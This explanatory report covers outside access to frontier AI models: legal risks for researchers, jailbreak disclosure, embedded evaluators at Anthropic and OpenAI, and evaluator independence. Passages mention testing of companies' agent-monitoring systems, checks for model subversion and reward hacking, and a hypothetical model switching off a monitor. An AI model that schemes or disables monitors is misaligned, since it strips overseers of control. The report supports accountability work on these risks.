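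Companies have shown they can relax these rules. For a public testing event at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models through APIs that did not ban people for inappropriate prompts. The organisers provided secure laptops and a procedure for reporting flaws. Researchers working from their own offices for a year are harder to supervise, but a company could give them separate accounts and monitor those more closely.

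### Computer-misuse and copyright law

Losing an account is the more likely penalty, but researchers also worry about being sued or prosecuted. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access, and lets companies sue for certain losses. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the law by ruling that someone who is allowed to open a database doesn't violate the Act merely by using its contents for an improper purpose.

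Harrington and Vermeulen therefore think a researcher who sends forbidden prompts through a legitimate account has arguably only breached the terms of service. But the court left open whether a person must overcome a technical barrier to exceed authorised access, and it is unclear whether a model's safety filter would count as one. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute security research done purely in good faith. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not cover tests for problems such as political bias, which many people wouldn't call security research.

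Copyright law adds a smaller risk, which is greatest for research on image generators. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. EU member states must criminalise attacks on information systems. The Cyber Resilience Act encourages but does not require them to spare good-faith security researchers.

Warnings that AI testers could be sued are easier to find than actual lawsuits. The legal uncertainty still burdens researchers, particularly independent ones, who have no university lawyer to ask. NTIA, a US federal agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, notes in *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* that several commenters asked for legal protection for research into AI risks.

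### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed such a protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked companies for a legal commitment not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical commitment not to suspend those researchers' accounts for that work. To keep companies from choosing only friendly researchers, independent bodies such as universities could vouch for applicants, or the company could offer an impartial appeal.

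The risk that attackers would claim to be researchers is a weak objection to the legal commitment. A company that promises not to sue can still block an account while it investigates, and the promise covers only people who followed the rules, so a thief who sold stolen data could not use it as a defence.

The objection is much stronger against the technical commitment. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for dangerous requests and 100 belong to genuine researchers. If only 5% of the other 9,900 users falsely claim to be doing research, the company receives 495 false claims and 100 true ones, and it can't let everyone who makes the claim continue. Checking people before they start testing solves most of this problem, but it causes delay and gives whoever does the checking the power to refuse. A university would probably refuse fewer of the company's critics than the company would, but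 it can't vouch for researchers who don't belong to one.

Companies have adopted more of the legal commitment than the technical one. By August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly protected good-faith security research, but Harrington and Vermeulen couldn't establish whether any of the six developers protected people who reported other safety problems. Under the 2026 terms of both companies' credit programmes, researchers can be suspended, except where Anthropic has individually approved an exemption.

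### Reporting a flaw

A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a model needs to tell its developer, and possibly the developer's competitors, because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends standard report forms, company programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs, and a shared centre that would pass reports to every affected developer.

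Reporting has improved since then, mostly for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a disclosure policy with a form for security flaws, and bounties for defects in its systems and filters. After the US government's restrictions on Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic opened another programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic also drafted a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to SecurityBrief US, the draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how widely it works, how easy it is to turn into a weapon and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

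A shared scale could spare researchers from arguing with each company about how serious a finding is, but it suits some findings much better than others. A report that a model misleads elderly users about their medicines would score close to zero, because no safeguard has failed and nobody has gained a dangerous ability. The 2025 proposal for broader programmes was meant for cases like this.

Reporting can also delay publication. Keeping a working attack secret while the company fixes it is reasonable, but without an agreed deadline, the researcher may either wait indefinitely or publish and risk losing their account.

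### Publishing the results

Researchers who only use credits on a public model already have their data, so the company has few ways to stop them from publishing. OpenAI asks researchers to read its sharing and publication policy before applying. Anthropic's description of its credit programme includes no publication conditions. Terms matter more when a study relies on the company's own records, because the company can decide what the researcher sees.

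Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot that year in which METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford studied how people use Claude. The company picked them for their expertise and because it already knew and trusted them. Each group wrote its own questions, such as whether Claude ever pushes back on a user. Claude then read about 250,000 conversations per group, answered the questions and sorted the open-ended answers into clusters. The groups received descriptions and counts of the clusters, but never the conversations.

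Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential company information and information that might help people break its rules. The partners could publish findings that embarrassed the company. These terms are far better than those of the medical-school contract described earlier, which let the sponsor treat all results as confidential.

Anthropic still made the final decision about which data to share. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of each group's open-ended clusters and gave a brief reason each time. For Oxford, it also dropped all the answers to one question because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. These losses are small, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the missing clusters mattered.

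The larger weakness is that the partners had to trust Claude's reading of the conversations. Anthropic warned them that Claude sometimes interprets conversations too negatively, and that it will find a problem in every conversation if told to look for one. Before the main run, the groups could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where they could read the originals and check Claude's labels. The pilot also left out business and API customers, so its results offer little evidence of how companies use Claude.

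Privacy is the main justification for these limits, and Anthropic tested the risk. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. If larger trials produce the same result, Anthropic could offer the same arrangement to groups it doesn't already know.

### Public computing and grants

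Researchers can avoid some of these conditions by using computing and funding from a government. Through the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, the National Science Foundation allocates computing and other resources to US-based researchers. Public officials choose the projects, but companies donated much of what they allocate. By 2024 Microsoft had given $20 million in computing credits, along with access to models including GPT-4. OpenAI had given $1.25 million in credits for work on safety, evaluations and effects on society, enough for 1,250 of its own full-sized grants. Anthropic also gave credits, but not for research on model safety. By limiting how their credits can be used, donors can influence what researchers study without reviewing applications.

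The UK's AI Research Resource depends less on donations. It gives researchers time on publicly funded supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost the government £225 million. They can train their own models there or run published ones without asking a developer's permission.

Studying the inside of a very large model is hard even with powerful computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University with $9 million from the National Science Foundation, runs such models on shared machines. Researchers anywhere can send instructions to read or change a model's internal values and get the results back. This is close to the deepest access that Bucknall and Trager described, but only for models whose weights are public. Researchers don't need a company's consent for each experiment, though the service depends on companies continuing to publish good models.

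The largest dedicated source of funding for academic and independent AI safety research is probably the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among its first backers. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. A team with one of these grants can hire staff for years, which no credit programme allows. To test GPT-6.2 Astra, however, it still needs an OpenAI account and must follow the same usage policy as everyone else.

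## Evaluators working inside the companies

A researcher with a small grant and an API account studies the model that customers use. A few outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, on company laptops, with access to some of the models and records that the companies' own safety teams use. They see much more than other outsiders, but the companies still decide how much of the evidence the public sees.

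### From document reviews to on-site work

The embedded agreements grew out of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark each place where a conclusion relied on this non-public evidence, so readers could see what they had to take on trust.

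In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That month it also described how one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, evaluators could read the raw reasoning text of internal models at four companies. METR stated at the start that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, which readers could not otherwise have known.

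These reviews could be unfavourable. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as an internal survey of how staff used the company's models. METR saw some of this evidence but did not judge whether Anthropic was right not to publish it.

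Anthropic also kept a veto over some reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of their text. It redacted nothing, and their conclusions did not change. The work began under these terms, but METR published the review on 20 October, after Anthropic had announced better ones.

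A company's veto over publication can affect what the public learns even if the company never changes a published review. If it blocks one critical review out of five reviews, readers see only the other four, each with an accurate statement that the company removed nothing. Evaluators may also soften their wording to avoid a veto.

OpenAI first let evaluators examine its internal systems on site in the summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found weaknesses in the company's monitoring.

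OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had done so. The terms were worse on this point than in some earlier reviews, although the evaluators had deeper access. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in the future.

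### The dispute over publication

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He also committed his company to admitting independent evaluators and giving them access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

The pledges left open who would control what the evaluators wrote. In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared the findings could leak trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a later Reuters story, quotes a person familiar with the talks on why this was hard to settle: information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a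 new training method that greatly improves a model's ability to do research is a valuable secret, but it may also make a recent safety assessment out of date. According to CNA, the companies also worried that evaluators' staff could take what they learned to rivals.

METR published its own proposal on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and any limits on access. Private interviews matter because an employee is less likely to admit that a test was rushed if a manager is listening. Under METR's approach, a company may still redact its secrets, but METR can disclose that information was removed and whether any finding depends significantly on it, so readers can tell that the report is incomplete.

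Anthropic announced METR's new access the next day. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the company had recently become more open.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access. In October, METR was the only evaluator in this tier.

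SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Until then, Anthropic can block SecureBio's work just as it could block METR's older reviews.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Without such encouragement, employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may hesitate to talk to an outsider, even one with access to internal documents.

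Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and it can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. Reuters describes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as off limits to METR, while UA.News lists them as categories that Anthropic may remove from METR's reports.

The difference between being unable to publish information and never seeing it matters most for architecture. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numerical values and less in written text, reading the text would be a weaker safeguard. An evaluator who knew about the design but couldn't publish it could still warn that the safeguard had weakened, whereas one who had never seen it might not think to check.

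Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. METR's staff are similarly close to daily work, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave. Experts told Reuters that the companies' freedom to choose their evaluators raises doubts about independence.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

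On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up AI development inside Anthropic. This question is central to safety because systems that greatly speed up their own development could acquire dangerous abilities with little warning. Outsiders could not have answered it by testing public models.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic announced employee-like access nine weeks into the work, two weeks before it ended. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that the project had begun well before the embedded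 programme and was separate from it. The study is good evidence of what an evaluator can learn with deep access, but weaker evidence of how much Anthropic will let METR publish under the new terms.

Anthropic gave METR data on several stages of training, the computing used in each, and test results for unreleased models. METR also saw forecasts of future models' performance, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of part of the report. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, codenames that Anthropic supplied in place of its internal ones.

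METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The METR staff on the project disagreed among themselves, but most held this view.

The estimate is based partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

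This ratio measures how fast the models improved, not how much AI helped. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain it. If the causes simply add up, the other 20% would by itself have raised the pace to

1 + 0.2 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.18

times the old rate. AI would then have multiplied the pace by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. This is only a rough calculation, since both the ratio and the 80% are uncertain.

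Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those using its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity is not the same as a company's progress. An evaluator that relied only on staff statements could have reported a much larger effect.

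### What access added and what Anthropic redacted

Access to unreleased models changed the conclusions about Anthropic's rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the internal models' scores rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for it. METR says its estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document because it included newer models.

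METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but wrote that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

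The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would not have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. Even a reviewer who couldn't publish the number could warn readers that the public version made it seem lower than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

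Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study of acceleration. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

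Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thought ideal.

The problem is clearest in METR's analysis of what might slow Anthropic down. METR found no evidence of a significant obstacle in data, computing or the search for better algorithms in the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in the result. After a shorter visit, it might have reached a different conclusion. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outside experts can't check it for anything METR missed.

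McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would disclose commercially sensitive information and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. He called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a strong argument against publishing a recipe. But Anthropic benefits commercially from every redaction it justifies on safety grounds, and readers can't tell which reason applies to which passage. The company could reduce this problem by showing the same evidence to a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms. If the two teams independently reached similar conclusions, readers would depend less on METR.

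The study was also a limited test of whether Anthropic would let evaluators publish unwelcome findings, because McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and Amodei had already warned publicly that progress was too fast. METR's criticism of the August report was more awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, but the company let it stand.

Anthropic had a much broader right to redact in this study than the one it described in October for embedded evaluators. An explanation of why research has sped up does not obviously count as customer data, legal advice or model architecture. METR's next reports should therefore contain more evidence if Anthropic keeps to narrow categories. Removing similar material again would show that Anthropic interprets those categories more broadly than its description suggested.

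### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four will begin with alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in detail, and the table compares these with METR's three earlier arrangements.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, August–October | METR embedded at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
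|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One from each | About 2.5 full-time | Six | Six | Number not announced |
| Duration | Three weeks | Eleven weeks | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| Systems | Internal code and documents | Research data, results for unreleased models | Similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
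| Contact with employees | Some technical staff | About 15 interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved employees | No interviews announced |
| What the company may redact | Sensitive information | Any non-public information | Narrow categories | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can evaluators disclose redactions? | Not independently | Yes | Yes, and dispute them | Yes, and explain their effect | Yes, if they affected the conclusions |

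Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It will analyse models during training to find faults. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish its findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's analysis could be among the first white-box work by outsiders on a closed model. METR will carry out two assessments, one on alignment and one on monitoring. Both focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

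Apollo will test four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on one another. For example, a log with no recorded attempts supports the third claim only if OpenAI's monitoring would have caught an attempt, which is close to the fourth claim.

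OpenAI limits the work to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. For instance, if Apollo examined logs from March to June and found nothing, it could not rule out an attempt in July. OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or damaging to its intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may struggle to tell why something was withheld.

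### Approved contacts and attestation

Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that a model switched off a monitor during internal use. If the engineer is not on the approved list, OpenAI learns of the contact before Apollo hears the details. Apollo can then look for the event in the logs it is allowed to see. If those logs don't cover the week it happened, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI can decline. Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

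Attestation has a reasonable purpose. Employees can be wrong or repeat rumours about projects they don't work on, and a company should have a chance to correct mistakes before an evaluator publishes them. A formal statement also gives readers something they can hold the company to later.

The rule on approved contacts is harder to defend. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping casual leaks, but it could protect its secrets with only the redactions and attestation it already uses to control publication. The rule also requires Apollo to report approaches from people who are not on the list, whether OpenAI overlooked them or did not want them there. An employee with a serious worry therefore knows that the company will hear about the conversation, and may keep quiet.

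### Transluce's terms

Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work on site from early December with models including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the raw reasoning text and many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and can use some of their own tests and software. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's time, and must approve each staff member in advance.

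Transluce controls what its report says, subject to redactions. But it is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to study. If its researchers found that an internal model deceives its users far more often than the public version, the public report would leave that out.

An unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety practices. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Someone other than OpenAI's managers will therefore have the full findings, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

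### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She compared their position to that of an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. She also said that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

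OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen these relationships and to help establish best practice across the industry. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

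The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". The absence of an industry standard may explain why the four agreements differ, but Altman himself set the standard for this promise, and people know roughly what an OpenAI employee can see without an industry standard. A month earlier, Anthropic had also shown that a company could come much closer to that level of access. Some reporting standards do exist, and Transluce plans to use one published by the AI Evaluator Forum to document its working conditions.

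OpenAI has better arguments for limiting access than the one it gave. It is admitting four organisations at once, and each additional person with broad access increases the risk of a leak. An evaluator with a narrow question may not need the whole company's messages, which include personal matters and unrelated business. The scale is also a clear improvement on the summer pilot, in which two researchers worked for three weeks, a total of six person-weeks. Apollo's six researchers would provide about 100 person-weeks over four months if they work full-time.

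Anthropic has given METR far broader access than OpenAI has granted anyone. But evaluators in Anthropic's first tier can't publish without its approval, whereas Apollo and Transluce can publish their conclusions even if OpenAI dislikes them.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks all four evaluators are good choices, but reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and instead linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for independent assessments of safety controls. He fears the company is replacing a strong promise with a weaker one, and hopes the pilot will instead lead to the fuller access Altman described.

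Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not agreed on the details. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for during the pilot, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Outsiders otherwise almost never see refused requests, so even a short list would help them judge whether OpenAI is protecting specific secrets or avoiding particular questions.

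## Choosing and paying evaluators

Transluce can publish a list of what OpenAI refused to show it, but OpenAI chose Transluce for the pilot and can still decide against the larger assessment planned for 2027. Nearly every outside evaluation of a closed model depends on the developer's goodwill in this way. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes "a lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies, with possible conflicts of interest and no uniform rules for handling them.

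### How a developer can influence an evaluator

A developer can get a favourable report without asking anyone to be dishonest, by hiring the evaluator it expects to give the most favourable opinion. Accountants call this opinion shopping. Suppose five evaluators would study the same model and honestly put the chance of a serious failure at 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 8%. A developer that has read their earlier reports can guess which of them will say 2% and hire that one. The public then reads 2%, although the average of the five estimates is 5%.

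Once the work begins, the evaluator relies on the company for money, computing or the model itself, and would usually like the arrangement to continue. Let V be the value to the evaluator of future work with the company, and let q₁ and q₂ be the chances of another invitation after a mild report and after a harsh one. If the evaluator softens its report, there is a probability c that outsiders find out, which would cost it L in lost reputation. Softening pays if

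(q₁ − q₂) × V > c × L

Suppose future work is worth $10 million to an evaluator, and a harsh report cuts the chance of another invitation from 90% to 50%. Softening the report then gains the evaluator $4 million on average. If outsiders would discover the softening 10% of the time, and discovery would cost the evaluator $20 million, the expected loss is only $2 million. A third party that assigned evaluators would make the chances of another invitation after a soft or harsh report (q₁ and q₂) equal, so softening would gain nothing. A central fund that paid the fees would reduce the value of the future work at stake (V). Repeat tests that raised the chance of discovery (c) to 30% would bring the expected loss to $6 million, more than the gain.

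Few evaluators would make this calculation deliberately. The pressure is more likely to affect small decisions, such as whether to call a result "concerning" or "notable".

V includes access as well as money. For an organisation that exists to study frontier models, access may be worth more than any fee, so refusing payment does not remove the incentive. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions of an independent evaluation, cannot address a company's use of future access to influence a current evaluation.

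### What evaluators receive now

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens. The theft of about $600,000 worth of METR's credits in March gives some idea of how large this support can be. METR also depends heavily on companies' cooperation, and labels 19 of the 22 risk assessments and model evaluations on its website as partnerships. The three without company involvement all cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

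OpenAI described its general approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers all outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as support such as API credits, though some decline it. No payment depends on the results. The company argues that evaluators need stable funding, which is true, particularly for small organisations that can't raise as much from donors as METR does.

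However, the contract excerpts that OpenAI published with this statement require its written approval before publication and treat the terms of the agreement as confidential. An evaluator bound by such a clause could not tell readers how much OpenAI had paid it unless the company agreed. The embedded agreements of November 2026 are more open about payment, since Transluce has published the main terms of its agreement, including that it takes no payment.

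Other ties can matter as much as fees. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might still be bought has a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that its pilot builds on earlier joint research in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming. That experience makes Apollo better at the job, but may also make it harder for Apollo to conclude that the earlier work missed something.

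### Accenture and the open letter

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

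Accenture was already a major business partner of Anthropic, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's business, even if Anthropic paid the evaluation fee in full and never complained.

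Researchers published an open letter the same day, asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP report, counts more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI is based. Tom's Guide attributes the letter to a group of evaluators, some of whom may compete with Accenture for this work. The letter set three minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

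- No frontier AI company owns or governs it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- It accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture clearly fails the second condition. The letter would still let a developer pay an evaluator a fixed fee, so it objects to Accenture's other business with Anthropic, not the payment.

Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm understands how businesses use AI in practice. A large consultancy can also hire quickly, and it has income from other clients if Anthropic drops it. Anthropic says it will pay directly because the work is urgent, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing work with METR that METR would fund itself. These are reasonable grounds for a temporary arrangement, but a five-year investment plan gives neither company much reason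 to replace it quickly.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing how companies choose and pay auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Large polluting plants there had to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a test of an alternative, conducted with the state's regulator.

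Experimenters randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. Plants in one group kept the old system. In the other, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians visited a random sample of plants soon after the audits and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched these repeat measurements.

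Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, when about 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, which suggests that the new rules changed their behaviour and that the improvement didn't come simply from finding more honest auditors.

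Average emissions from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at those that had polluted the most and risked the heaviest penalties. This drop required a regulator that would act on an honest report. In AI, an honest evaluation may have much less effect on a developer's behaviour if nobody is ready to respond to it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The central fee was also higher than plants usually paid, which may have let auditors afford to work carefully. The bonus for accuracy came later, but all auditors in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so the only evidence of its effect is a before-and-after comparison. Adopting central payment alone might not produce the same 80% fall in false reports.

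Chimney smoke is also easier to audit than a language model. Two technicians measuring the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. Two evaluators looking for deception in a model may use different tests and disagree for good reasons, so a difference between their results is much weaker evidence that one of them has been lenient.

### Company-funded drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 27% more often (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 company-funded ones would do so.

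The company-funded studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, and were favourable 34% more often than those of other studies, so a reader who checked only the methods would have missed much of the difference.

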